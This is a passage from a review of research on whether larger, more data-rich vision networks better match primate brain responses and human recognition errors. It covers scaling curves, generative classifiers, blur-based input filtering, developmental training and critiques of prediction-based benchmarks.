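The second term is the misalignment due to a network that is too small, and the third is the misalignment due to too little data. Compute grows with the product of $N$ and $D$, so for a fixed amount of compute, increasing one means reducing the other. The best split was $D \propto C^{0.7}$ and $N \propto C^{0.3}$. With ten times the compute, that means showing about five times as many images to a network about twice as large.

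This result doesn't establish how to make vision models more human-like, for two reasons. First, Gokce and Schrimpf's overall score averages the four brain areas and behaviour, so the split might differ for behaviour alone. Second, most of the networks made 100 passes over their training images, however many there were, so a larger sample also meant more image presentations. The formula therefore can't separate the benefit of seeing new images from that of longer training.

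Alignment depended on what the images showed as well as how many there were. The researchers trained 18-layer ResNets on several other collections. With up to 11 million images from the larger ImageNet collection, alignment was close to the curve for ordinary ImageNet and Ecoset. With Places365, which has 1.8 million pictures of scenes such as kitchens and forests, it was below that curve. Training on 1.2 million handwritten digits, about as many images as in ImageNet, hardly improved alignment.

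Network design mattered mainly when data was scarce. ResNets and EfficientNets predicted brain responses fairly well before any training, while ConvNeXts and vision transformers needed many images to catch up. With enough data, all designs reached similar levels. Behavioural alignment started near zero for every design, so a network has to learn it.

The gains in alignment from scale were smallest in V1, grew along the pathway to IT, and were largest for behaviour. Self-supervised ResNets and 94 ready-made networks, including CLIP and DINOv2, followed the same pattern as supervised ResNets. The ready-made networks with extensive training matched primate behaviour better, but their neural alignment also levelled off.

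### Networks more accurate than people

In the behavioural test, a simple classifier on top of the network is trained on 2,160 labelled images and then classifies 240 others. The score is the correlation between the network's pattern of confusions and the pattern in primates. For example, if people often mistake a dark picture of a dog for a bear and almost never for a chair, a network with the same tendency would score well. This test is not the model-vs-human benchmark, and its score differs from error consistency, which doesn't measure whether the confusions are similar.

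A rising curve on this test therefore doesn't mean that networks agree more with people on which sketches or noisy photographs are difficult. In the BiT-M family, that agreement did not grow steadily with size.

Gokce and Schrimpf found that behavioural alignment rose closely with ordinary classification accuracy. This makes sense while networks are less accurate than people. An inaccurate network makes many mistakes that no person would make. As it improves, it stops making those first, so a larger share of its remaining mistakes are on pictures that people also find hard.

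Once a network is as accurate as people, further gains have to come from pictures that people get wrong, such as a dark dog they mistake for a bear. A classifier that was almost never wrong or unsure would leave very few confusions to compare with people's. The fitted curve, however, assumes that alignment keeps rising with compute indefinitely. Noisy Student's low error consistency is one reason to doubt this, although the low score is partly due to the model's high accuracy. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that their curves may not hold beyond the sizes and datasets they tested.

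### Eight sets of brain recordings

The plateau in neural alignment might have been specific to a few hundred recording sites in monkeys, so Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) tested for it on eight datasets in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*. Three datasets contain recordings from electrodes in monkeys' brains, and five come from people. Two of the human datasets use functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen to show where the brain is active. The other three use EEG or MEG, which measure electrical or magnetic signals outside the head to show when the brain is active.

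Alignment levelled off in all eight. Adding images again helped more than adding parameters, and extra parameters stopped helping sooner. The researchers fitted the curves only to the networks they had trained for the earlier study, but ready-made networks, including much larger ones, followed the same curves. The plateaus were higher for the MRI data and the electrode recordings than for EEG and MEG.

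The height of a plateau depends partly on how many recordings researchers have for estimating the weights that link a network's activity to brain responses. Gokce and colleagues found that using more recordings for this step raised the scores steadily, and by more than any other change they tried. A ceiling of 0.48 therefore doesn't mean that networks lack about half of what the brain represents, because the fitted weights may fail to extract some of what is there. The limited number of recordings affects the height of the plateau more than its existence, since the same limit applies to every network in a comparison. Measures that don't rely on such weights also levelled off.

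Training on brain data was more promising than scaling up further. The researchers trained a small vision transformer to fit both ImageNet photographs and recorded brain responses, alternating between the two. Alignment rose with the number of recordings and showed no clear sign of levelling off within the available data. The improvement carried over to other datasets and other kinds of recording. Training on one EEG dataset with an especially weak signal, however, made alignment slightly worse.

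### More accurate networks, worse predictions

Two years before Gokce and Schrimpf's study, scaling had looked even less promising. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) reported that the early link between better classification and better predictions of IT neurons had reversed. In published Brain-Score results for 104 networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy predicted IT responses less well on all three sets of recordings they examined.

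They repeated the test with 135 ready-made networks and more detailed recordings from two monkeys. Each monkey saw 14 photographs many times, with its gaze fixed on a different point each time. This produced a map of which parts of a photograph made the neurons respond. The recordings cover 95 neurons from regions that respond strongly to faces but also to other objects.

The more accurate networks again did worse. Training on extra images or deliberately misleading ones, using transformers, and learning without labels did not prevent this. In the maps, the neurons responded to faces, other objects and things that usually accompany a face, whereas the units in very accurate networks that best fitted the neurons responded strongly to the background. Background is often useful for naming an ImageNet photograph, so these networks may have gained accuracy by using it and become less like IT as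 a result.

The evidence for a decline is weaker than the evidence that the old improvement has ended. In one of Linsley and colleagues' examples, which shows a plateau, a small ConvNeXt with 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet predicted the neurons as well as a large ResNet with 84.9%. There were also only 28 photographs, and faces are not among ImageNet's categories, as the researchers point out. But they say the three earlier sets of recordings, which were not chosen for faces, gave the same result.

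Linsley and colleagues also showed that a network can be accurate and still predict these neurons well. They trained six networks to classify ImageNet while relying on the parts of each picture that people had marked as important for recognising the object. These marks came from an online game and covered about 200,000 ImageNet photographs. On average, the six networks predicted the neurons significantly better than the best of the 135 others, but they still accounted for only 50 to 60% of the variation. Because the six included both CNNs and transformers, how networks are trained seems to matter more here than their design.

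### DINOv3 and the type of image

Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in a Meta study, *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*. They found that larger networks, longer training and more suitable images all made networks more brain-like. They trained eight versions of DINOv3, a vision transformer that learns from images without labels or text, and compared them with brain data from eight people in an MRI scanner and four in an MEG scanner.

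Four of the versions differ in size but were trained on the same 1.7 billion images with the same settings. The score is the average correlation between predicted and recorded MRI responses. It looks low partly because it isn't corrected for noise, so it can't be compared with Gokce and Schrimpf's figures.

| Version | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 21 million | 0.096 |
| Base | 86 million | 0.101 |
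| Large | 300 million | 0.105 |
| Giant | 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

Each step up in size made the network about four times larger and brought a statistically significant gain, mainly in brain regions far from V1. But the gains shrank from 0.005 to 0.004 to 0.002, which looks much more like the approach to a plateau than steady growth. Raugel and colleagues also trained a version with 7 billion parameters and report a score of about 0.09 for it. That version wasn't part of this comparison and the scores may not be calculated in quite the same way, but its score doesn't suggest that growth resumes at larger sizes.

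Training had a much larger effect. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the score rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 at the end. It reached half its final value after about 2% of training, or roughly 800 million image presentations. Predictions for V1 and nearby areas improved first, and those for the prefrontal cortex took far longer. This fits Gokce and Schrimpf's finding that scale helps most with later stages of processing.

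The clearest result comes from varying what the images show. Three otherwise identical networks with 300 million parameters each learned from 10 million images: one from everyday photographs, one from satellite pictures, and one from microscope pictures of cells. All three became more brain-like than an untrained network, but the one trained on everyday photographs was clearly ahead, even in V1, where one might expect simple edges to be enough. Network size and the number of images were the same for all three, so neither can explain the difference.

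### Why the studies seem to disagree

Linsley and colleagues found a decline, Gokce and Schrimpf found a plateau, and Raugel and colleagues found an increase. Much of the difference between these results comes from which part of the same curve they looked at and what they plotted it against.

Gokce and Schrimpf included networks trained on a single image per category. These networks classify very poorly, and most of the rise in neural alignment occurs between them and ordinary ImageNet networks. Linsley and colleagues tested only networks that had finished training. Nearly all of these were past that rise, where extra scale adds little and other differences between networks can determine the trend. Raugel and colleagues followed networks from the start of training, so they also observed the steep rise. They found only small differences between finished networks, but could detect them because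 the networks were so closely matched.

The studies also plot different variables on the horizontal axis. Linsley and colleagues used ImageNet accuracy, which can rise with a larger network, more training images or a better training procedure. A training procedure that gets its last few points of accuracy from image backgrounds could lower neural alignment even if increasing size and data does not. Gokce and Schrimpf varied size and data directly and used the same training procedure for most networks.

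Differences in the brain data explain only part of the disagreement. Gokce and Schrimpf's IT test uses one of the three earlier sets of recordings in which Linsley and colleagues found a decline. The choice of brain data may matter more for the results of Raugel and colleagues, who averaged over much of the human brain, including prefrontal areas where increasing network size still helped.

The controlled experiments suggest that similarity to human vision rises and then levels off as models and datasets grow. They also suggest that the type of image and the amount of training matter more than the number of parameters. Similarity declines only among ready-made networks, possibly because of how people train networks for high ImageNet scores.

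### Is text needed to predict brain responses?

CLIP's success raises the question of whether learning from text also makes a network more like the brain. The later visual areas respond to what things are as well as how they look, and captions contain a lot of information about what things are.

The 2026 brain-scaling study is evidence that networks can align with the brain without training on text. CLIP-type networks, which learn from images and text, reached about the same alignment as DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learned from images alone. Raugel and colleagues could even use DINOv3 to predict responses in two prefrontal areas usually associated with language. A correlation between a brain area and a network trained with text therefore doesn't prove that the text produced the correlation.

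Text could still help a little. CLIP and DINOv3 learned from different images, so a benefit from captions could have made up for less suitable images, or the reverse. Small advantages are also hard to detect near a plateau. A fair test would use the same images with and without text. Fang and colleagues did this for robustness and found that captions made no measurable difference.

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, give a reason to expect a small effect at most. They split the internal representations of many networks, which differed in design, task and training data, into hundreds of thousands of dimensions. Each dimension is a direction along which a network's response to pictures varies. Some dimensions occurred in nearly all the networks and others in only a few, and the widely shared ones matched human MRI responses best. Reducing a network to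 fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions hardly changed its similarity to the brain.

If so, these comparisons mostly detect what almost any network learns from natural images, with or without text. Anything that only CLIP learns from its captions would add little to the score. The same finding would explain why such different designs level off at similar scores. It could also point to a weakness of the method, because MRI responses are coarse and noisy and may reliably confirm only a few broad distinctions.

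## 2023 to 2026: generative models, blur and the limits of error agreement

In early 2023, CLIP and ViT-22B tied for the highest error consistency with people on the model-vs-human benchmark, at 0.28, compared with 0.43 between people. Both are discriminative models, which identify what a picture shows, whereas generative models produce a picture from a description. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) turned three image generators into classifiers and found that the errors of one, Google's Imagen, were more human-like than those of CLIP or ViT-22B.

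Hermann von Helmholtz argued in 1867 that the brain infers the likely causes of what reaches the senses, which requires some internal model of how the world produces images. If people see this way, a network that has learned to produce pictures may resemble them more than one that has only learned to sort pictures. But Wolff and colleagues later found that much of Imagen's success can be explained more simply by the small size of the pictures it receives, only 64 by 64 pixels.

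### How an image generator classifies

An image generator can estimate how probable a picture is, given the caption "A bad photo of a cat", and then do the same for "dog", "truck" and the other categories. If all 16 categories are equally likely beforehand, then by Bayes' rule the most likely category is the one whose caption makes the picture most probable.

Parti, one of the three generators, builds pictures piece by piece and gives this probability directly. Imagen and Stable Diffusion are diffusion models, so researchers have to approximate the probability. A diffusion model is trained to recover a clean picture from its caption and a copy with random noise added.

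To classify a picture $x$, Jaini and colleagues added noise to it and had the network reconstruct it once for every category name. They repeated this with different amounts of noise and chose the category $y$ whose reconstructions came closest to the original on average:

$$\hat y=\arg\min_{y}\ \text{mean over } t \text{ of}\ \; w_t\,\lVert x-\tilde x(x_t,y)\rVert^2$$

Here $x_t$ is a noisy copy, $\tilde x(x_t,y)$ is the reconstruction made with the caption for category $y$, and $t$ runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (the most noise). The weight $w_t=e^{-7t}$ is 0.50 at $t=0.1$ but only 0.03 at $t=0.5$, so the least noisy copies count most. If the picture shows a cat, the caption "cat" should put ears and whiskers roughly where the original has them. The caption "truck" may add edges that the original lacks, which increases the distance. The method needs at least one reconstruction per category,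 so it is far too slow for everyday use.

### Imagen's scores

None of the three generators was trained as a classifier. The table compares them with CLIP, which can use one caption per category or average over 80 phrasings.

| Observer | Input size in pixels | Shape bias | OOD accuracy | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 64 × 64 | 99% | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 512 × 512 | 93% | 0.69 | 0.26 |
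| Parti | 256 × 256 | 92% | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| CLIP, one phrasing | 224 × 224 | 80% | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| CLIP, 80 phrasings | 224 × 224 | 57% | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| People | – | 96% | 0.72 | 0.43 |

All three generators had a shape bias of 92% to 99%, within the range of individual people. On images that set shape against texture, their errors were also more like people's than the discriminative networks' errors were. Given the drawing that people can see as a duck or a rabbit, Imagen and Stable Diffusion could reconstruct either animal, facing the way people see it.

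The table is weaker evidence that generation is the cause than the 99% figure alone would be. Only Imagen had higher error consistency than CLIP, and its lead of 0.03 is no larger than the difference between the 2021 benchmark's two ordinary ResNet-50s. The generators also used a single phrasing. With a single phrasing, CLIP's shape bias was 80% rather than 57%, so the generators' lead was 12 to 19 percentage points.

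Jaini and colleagues suspected that the noise used in training might explain the preference for shape. Noise hides fine texture before outlines, so a network trained on noisy images may come to rely on coarse structure. Across 60 networks, those that did better on blurred images tended to have a higher shape bias (a correlation of 0.59). Imagen recognised blurred images about as well as people did, but was much worse than people when only fine detail remained.

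To test the idea, they trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with diffusion-style noise. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%, and to 78% when they also added noise to the test images. However, adding noise to the test images lowered OOD accuracy from 0.57 to 0.43 and error consistency from 0.24 to 0.18. A network can therefore gain a strong preference for shape without generating images, and its errors can become less human-like as it does.

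Jaini and colleagues acknowledge that their three generators differ in size, training data, input resolution and text encoder. They leave open whether the brain represents pictures in a similar way to these generators, even if it uses a generative model.

### Shrinking the picture

Imagen normally generates a picture of 64 by 64 pixels, then enlarges it with two further networks. Jaini and colleagues used only the first stage, so they had to shrink every test picture to 64 by 64 pixels. Shrinking removes fine detail, much as blurring does. Both are forms of low-pass filtering, which keeps gradual changes in brightness and removes rapid ones.

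Wolff and colleagues gave the same treatment to a discriminative network, OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a large CLIP-type model trained on about 2 billion image-text pairs. They changed only the input pictures, not the network. In one test, they shrank the pictures to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarged them again. In another, they used Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. The blur's width, $\sigma$, was 2.5 pixels, so most of the weight came from within five pixels.

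| Observer | Error consistency | Shape bias | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, original pictures | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| CLIP, pictures shrunk to 64 × 64 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| CLIP, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

Blurring brought shape bias and accuracy to the human average and closed more than half of the gap in error consistency. It halved the gap compared with the previous record, Imagen's 0.31.

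This network was trained on five times as many image-text pairs as the CLIP model in the 2021 benchmark, but its error consistency on the original pictures was the same, 0.28. Removing detail from the test pictures therefore raised its agreement with people far more than the extra training pairs appear to have done.

The experiment shows that a network doesn't need to generate pictures to reach Imagen's error consistency. It doesn't show how Imagen would score with sharper pictures, because the researchers changed only CLIP's input. Input size also can't explain every result from 2023. Stable Diffusion and Parti received much larger pictures than Imagen and still had shape biases of 93% and 92%. Their training and the single phrasing may both have contributed to that preference for shape. But their error consistency was no higher than CLIP's, so only Imagen's results supported the idea that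 generating pictures leads to human-like errors.

Blurring also helped most of the other networks that Wolff and colleagues tested, including a ResNet, a BiT-M network and Noisy Student. With stronger blur, shape bias generally kept rising, while error consistency usually peaked and then fell. The effect was largest for CLIP-type networks, especially those that cut pictures into 14-pixel rather than 32-pixel patches. The best blur strength varied little with model size.

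The researchers then used an algorithm to search for the filter that would give CLIP the highest error consistency. The algorithm could strengthen or weaken each level of detail separately, but it found another low-pass filter, which reached 0.38. This figure may be slightly too high because the filter had 12,544 adjustable values and the search used all of the benchmark's images, fewer than 12,000, leaving none for a separate test. The researchers limited overfitting by forcing the filter to be smooth. The best simple blur had already reached 0.37, so a more complicated filter appears to add little.

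### What people see in 200 milliseconds

The lens of the eye slightly blurs the picture on a monitor, and the retina and early visual system weaken some of the remaining detail. Vision scientists measure this loss by showing people striped patterns and lowering the contrast between the light and dark stripes until people can no longer see them. They repeat this for stripes of different widths. The contrast sensitivity function gives the inverse of the lowest visible contrast for each width. If the lowest contrast people can see is 1% for wider stripes and 10% for narrower ones, their sensitivity is 100 for the wider stripes and 10 for the narrower.

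People are most sensitive to stripes of medium width when viewing time is unlimited, but to wider stripes when viewing is brief, so the visual system then behaves more like a blur filter. Participants in the model-vs-human experiments saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, whereas the networks received every pixel.

To estimate what people could see in that time, Wolff and colleagues used measurements that Donald Kelly published in 1979. Kelly had worked with moving or flickering stripes. A picture that appears suddenly and vanishes after 200 milliseconds contains a mixture of many flicker rates, so the researchers combined his results across those rates. They then compared the curve with Gaussian blurs of different widths. A Gaussian blur leaves stripes with the fraction

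$$G(f)=e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2 f^2}$$

of their contrast, where $f$ is the number of light-dark pairs per pixel. With $\sigma=2.5$, stripes that repeat every 40 pixels keep 93% of their contrast, those that repeat every 13 pixels keep about half, and those that repeat every 5 pixels keep less than 1%.

A Gaussian with a width of about 2.5 pixels best fitted human sensitivity and also gave the highest error consistency. This match depends partly on how the researchers measured the fit. They gave coarse detail more weight because it makes up most of the variation in natural pictures, so a poor fit at fine detail had little effect on the result.

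The researchers also applied the human sensitivity curve as a filter, and CLIP's error consistency reached 0.365. This is the best evidence that blur works by matching the input to human vision, because the curve came from unrelated experiments with striped patterns, whereas they had chosen the blur of 2.5 pixels for its benchmark score.

The curve still only approximates what participants saw, because it describes the faintest stripes people can detect, and most objects in the benchmark's pictures stand out much more clearly. The filter may remove more fine detail from a high-contrast picture than people lose when they look at it.

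### Training on a child's view

Other researchers have put the blur into training instead. Newborns see poorly, and the sharpness of their vision, their contrast sensitivity and their colour vision improve over several years. Some scientists think this slow start helps people learn to use overall shape, because they can't see fine texture at first.

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, imitated this development from birth to age 25. At the start of training, they strongly blurred the pictures and removed faint detail and most of the colour. They eased all three changes as training went on, based on measurements of vision in infants, children and adults.

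For contrast, the software split each picture into stripe patterns of different widths and directions and deleted those weaker than a threshold. At age $t$ in months, the threshold was

$$T_t=\frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1-C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\,1)}$$

where $P_{\max}$ is the power of the strongest pattern in the picture and $C_t$ is contrast sensitivity at that age, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set how high the threshold starts and how quickly it falls. Unlike ordinary blur, this rule can remove a faint coarse pattern and keep a strong fine one, such as a sharp outline.

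An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on Ecoset's 1.5 million photographs had an accuracy of 63.0% and a shape bias of 0.34. One version of the developmental training raised these to 65.0% and 0.70. Another, which passed through the early stages more slowly, reached a shape bias of 0.83 but lost 4.3 points of accuracy, and the slowest version reached 0.90. On a smaller set of only 280,000 photographs, the slowest version reached 0.94. That is higher than the 0.87 of ViT-22B, so a high shape bias requires neither a huge network nor a huge dataset. (Lu and colleagues report the median over the 16 categories, so small differences from other studies mean little.)

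Lu and colleagues trained networks with every combination of the three changes to find out which mattered most. The sharpness change alone gave a shape bias of 0.41, and sharpness with colour gave 0.44. Contrast sensitivity alone gave 0.73, and all three together gave 0.85. Earlier studies had concentrated on blur, which had a much smaller effect than contrast sensitivity in this experiment. Each result comes from a single trained network, but the gap between 0.44 and 0.73 is large.

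When the researchers shuffled the stages so that poor and good vision alternated at random, the network developed a weaker shape bias than when it went through the stages in their natural order. The benefit therefore doesn't come only from the greater variety of training images.

The preference for shape also held in a harder test, in which objects such as a teapot or a cat are visible only in how a natural scene is arranged. The slowest version, trained on ImageNet, identified 36% of these hidden shapes, compared with 9% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 14% for a ResNet-50 trained on repainted images, which is known for its high shape bias. Developmental training also made networks more accurate under noise, blur, bad weather and compression, often doubling their accuracy when these distortions were strong.

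In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to self-supervised networks, which learned from videos of objects without labels. They varied colour and sharpness to follow the development of infant vision, and added scenes that changed smoothly over short periods. Each of the three changes, and their combination, made the networks more robust to damaged images.

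Blurring images during training changes what a network learns to use, while blurring them only at the test removes information the network would otherwise use. Lu and colleagues tested their networks on sharp pictures, so the shape bias came from training. Blurring only at the test has so far worked much better for raising error consistency. Wolff and colleagues report that networks which Hojin Jang and Frank Tong trained on blurred images agreed with people only slightly more than standard ones, with error consistencies well below 0.2. This is probably because such networks learn to cope with blur and stop failing on the pictures that people's own blurred view makes difficult. Lu and colleagues concentrated on shape and robustness, so their main results don't show whether a network with a human-like shape bias also makes human-like errors.

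### Why higher accuracy can lower agreement

Blurring made CLIP less accurate as well as more human-like, and the two changes are connected. As with Noisy Student, a difference in accuracy limits how high kappa can be. If a person is right on a share $p$ of the images and a network on a share $q$, they agree by chance on $e=pq+(1-p)(1-q)$ of them and can agree on at most $1-|p-q|$. The highest possible kappa is therefore

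$$\kappa_{\max}=\frac{1-|p-q|-e}{1-e}$$

For $p=0.72$ and $q=0.95$, this is (0.77 − 0.698) / (1 − 0.698), or about 0.24, which is below the 0.28 of unblurred CLIP. The limit tightens quickly as accuracy rises:

| Network's accuracy (person at 72%) | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|
| 72% | 1.00 |
| 78% | 0.84 |
| 84% | 0.66 |
| 90% | 0.44 |
| 95% | 0.24 |
| 99% | 0.05 |

A perfect network has a kappa of zero with anyone who makes errors. The name "error consistency" makes this slightly less obvious, because the measure also counts shared successes. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that errors are more informative than successes when both observers are usually right.

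The benchmark calculates kappa separately for each type and strength of distortion, and people and CLIP differ in accuracy much more in some of these conditions than they do on average. Their average accuracies, 72% for people and 78% for CLIP, would allow a kappa of 0.84, far above CLIP's score of 0.28, but larger differences within a condition lower the limit. Suppose people get 90% of the pictures right in one condition and 54% in another, while a network gets 78% in both. The averages are still 72% and 78%, but the limits are 0.57 and 0.50. Klein and colleagues found that the limit is very low in many of the benchmark's conditions.

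The benchmark also rewards higher OOD accuracy, so no network can get the best possible score on both measures. Wolff and colleagues calculated the best combinations of the two scores that any set of answers could achieve. Within each condition, they gave each image a weight, which was higher if more people had recognised it. For each possible number of correct answers, the best choice is to be right on the images with the highest weights. They then combined the results across conditions.

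The maximum possible error consistency peaked at 0.674, at an accuracy of 0.67, and fell towards zero as accuracy approached 100%. Blurred CLIP had an error consistency of 0.37 at an accuracy of 0.72, well below the maximum for that accuracy.

A network can agree with people more than they agree with one another. For example, if three people each recognise half of the images and their errors are unrelated, kappa between any two of them is 0. A network that is right exactly when at least two of them are right agrees with each person on 75% of the images, which gives a kappa of 0.5. The best-possible answers benefit from the same effect, and they even fit errors that particular participants made by accident. The value of 0.674 is therefore a mathematical limit, and a network that had never used the participants' answers would have little chance of reaching it. For the same reason, a network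 that reached the human value of 0.43 wouldn't necessarily behave like an individual person.

Wolff and colleagues believe that the conflict between accuracy and agreement is not only a product of the formula, because a network that recognises more than people do must be using features that people don't use. That is plausible for pictures no person can make out. But people also make mistakes because their attention lapses or their hand slips, and a network can avoid those mistakes without using different features.

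### Which rankings survive

Early error-consistency studies reported scores without any measure of uncertainty. Klein and colleagues used bootstrapping to estimate it. They drew images at random from each condition, allowing repeats, until they had as many as in the original test, then recalculated the scores. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval.

The gap between people and networks survives, and so does the broad order of the networks. The rank correlation of 0.88 between the original and the resampled rankings means that about 94% of pairs kept their order. (Klein and colleagues write 88%, but this kind of correlation is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in reverse order.)

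The order of networks close together in the ranking is uncertain because each network's interval overlaps with those of its neighbours. Overlap doesn't prove that two networks are equal, especially when both classified the same images. Rankings based on a single distortion are even less certain.

Klein and colleagues found the same problem in Brain-Score, which uses the 2021 human answers for one of its tests. A CLIP-trained vision transformer kept first place there, but any of the top ten networks could have been second. The intervals behind these rankings are estimates, because Brain-Score doesn't store the networks' individual answers.

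Too few images can also lower the scores of very accurate networks. If a network happens to classify every image in a small sample correctly, its kappa for that sample is zero, even if it would be higher on a larger sample. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials for each observer, with accuracies near 75% and not above 90%. Most conditions in the 2021 benchmark have only 160 to 640 images.

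Their analysis doesn't include Imagen or ViT-22B, so it doesn't settle whether Imagen really beat CLIP. Imagen's lead was only 0.03, so that claim needs its own confidence interval. Blurring raised CLIP's error consistency by three times that amount, in the same network and on all the types of distortion, so that result is much less likely to be due to chance.

### Hidden agreement or an adjusted score?

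Lowering CLIP's accuracy to match people's raises the highest kappa it can reach, but that isn't enough to explain the effect of blurring on kappa. For example, if a person is right on 72% of the images and a network on 78%, with a kappa of 0.28, they are both right on about 61% of the images. If some of the network's correct answers are then changed to errors at random until it is also right on 72%, the share that both get right falls to about 57%, and kappa falls to 0.24.

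If a network loses accuracy at random, a positive kappa always falls, even when the network's accuracy moves closer to people's. For kappa to rise to 0.37, the network has to lose most of its accuracy on images that people also fail to recognise. The calculation treats the whole benchmark as one condition, so its figures are only illustrative, but the direction is the same in every condition. Blur evidently makes CLIP fail on more of the images that people find difficult.

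This supports the view that part of the gap between people and CLIP came from a difference in their input. CLIP could use detail that people hardly saw in 200 milliseconds, and it recognised pictures that they couldn't. Without that detail, its errors looked more like theirs. The comparison on original pictures may therefore have understated how human-like CLIP's way of recognising objects is.

Observers that share a blurred input may still recognise objects in different ways. If an object is too small to survive the blur, any observer that depends on coarse detail is likely to miss it, whatever method it uses to recognise the rest. Some of the rise from 0.28 to 0.37 may reflect only these shared limits.

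The change in shape bias is weaker evidence of how CLIP sees. Texture consists largely of fine detail, so blurring a picture of a cat with elephant skin removes much of the skin texture but leaves the cat's shape. With a slightly stronger blur and no new training, a ResNet-101 reached a shape bias of 0.80, well above CLIP's 0.60 on unblurred images. If people also lose much of the texture in a brief glance, their 96% shape bias may partly reflect the limits of the eye, and not only a preference for shape.

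Showing people the images for longer would help separate these explanations. With more time, people can see finer detail, so CLIP's errors should match theirs best with less blur. Wolff and colleagues didn't try this because people would make fewer errors, a larger share of those errors would be accidental, and participants would have time to move their eyes over the picture.

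## 2022 to 2026: do scaled models use the same visual information as people?

Two observers can fail on the same blurred photographs and still use different visual information to recognise the others. One might identify an airplane by its outline and the other by the blue sky around it. If airplanes nearly always appear against the sky, neither accuracy nor error consistency will show this difference, but testing both observers on a picture of an airplane in a kitchen would.

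In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues argued that most of the evidence for human-like networks has this weakness. Later experiments deliberately changed particular properties of the images. Networks trained on far more images were better at recognising objects from broken outlines, but networks were still worse than people at recognising silhouettes. Training on several views of the same scene produced the largest gain in perceiving three-dimensional shape.

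### What a good prediction can hide

Bowers and colleagues distinguish between prediction-based and controlled experiments. In a prediction-based experiment, researchers measure how well a network predicts the responses of people or monkeys to a large, varied set of images. In a controlled experiment, they change one factor, for instance by replacing photographs with line drawings of the same objects, and compare how the change affects people and networks.

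A high score in a prediction-based experiment is hard to interpret because visual features tend to occur together. Faces resemble each other in shape, colour and texture. A neuron that responds to the shape of a face and a network unit that responds to skin colour will both be active for faces and inactive for cars, so the unit predicts the neuron's activity well.

Averaging can hide differences even when the original experiment was controlled. Brain-Score uses recordings from monkeys that viewed objects of varying size, position and orientation, but it gives each network a single number for all the images. When Bowers and colleagues wrote, half of Brain-Score's behavioural score was the mean over the 17 model-vs-human image sets. A network that behaved like people on false colours but not on line drawings could get the same score as one with the opposite pattern.

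The objection also applies to experiments that change only the network. Raugel and colleagues compared networks trained on everyday, satellite and microscope images and showed that the choice of training images affects how well a network predicts brain activity, but not which features of the everyday photographs the network and the brain both use.

The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes an experiment with monkeys in which leading networks seemed to predict brain activity equally well. The networks performed differently when researchers used them to create images meant to control how strongly neurons fired.

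The argument doesn't affect the accuracy results in this field, because a network that recognises more sketches than people do is more accurate however it does so. A good prediction is weak evidence that two observers use the same information, but a poor prediction is stronger evidence that they don't, if noise and differences in accuracy can't explain it.

### The replies

The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with replies from other researchers. In *Let's move forward*, James DiCarlo and colleagues (2023) objected that Bowers and colleagues had criticised neural networks without offering a better model. They also thought building a separate model for each phenomenon would fragment the field, and preferred to expand Brain-Score with more comparisons between models and people. Bowers and colleagues acknowledge that the models developed in psychology can't identify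 objects in ordinary photographs.

Tal Golan and colleagues (2023) replied in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language for expressing computational hypotheses* that one network's failure in an experiment counts against its particular design and training, but not against every network that researchers could build. Networks also have the advantage of working on any image, so researchers can test the same one on natural photographs and on pictures designed for the laboratory.

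Bowers and colleagues' claim that networks account for "almost no results from psychological research" is also too strong. Networks trained only to recognise objects reproduce several classic effects. They show the Thatcher effect, for example, in which people hardly notice that the eyes and mouth of a face are the wrong way up if the whole face is upside down. But networks of this kind don't reproduce how people perceive three-dimensional shape or partly hidden objects, and they lack the global advantage, which is people's tendency to take in an overall shape before its details.

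Wichmann and Geirhos took a middle position in their 2023 review, which distinguished statistical tools from computational models. A network that predicts which pictures people will confuse is useful as a tool even if it recognises the pictures differently from people. To judge it as a model, researchers have to say what they want it to explain and assess it on several qualities, not one score. By this standard, Wichmann and Geirhos considered deep networks promising but not yet adequate models of how people recognise objects at a glance.

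Together with Simon Kornblith, they also replied directly to Bowers and colleagues in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice* (2023). They argued that a model should both predict and explain, and that networks often overcome their limitations quickly. If they are right, some of the failures found in controlled experiments should shrink as networks and datasets grow.

### Joining the pieces of an outline

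People can recognise a frying pan from a drawing in which most of the outline is missing. The visual system joins the separate fragments into a continuous line, a process called contour integration. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025) tested this process in 50 people and more than 1,000 networks. Martin Schrimpf, one of the paper's authors, had helped create Brain-Score, but this study was a controlled experiment of the kind that Bowers and colleagues recommend.

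The researchers removed the backgrounds from photographs of 48 everyday objects, four in each of 12 categories. They turned the photographs into outlines and replaced each outline with separate elements placed along it. The elements were either dots, which have no direction, or short line segments that followed the direction of the outline. Each version had nine levels, from 12% to 100% of the elements that fit without overlapping.

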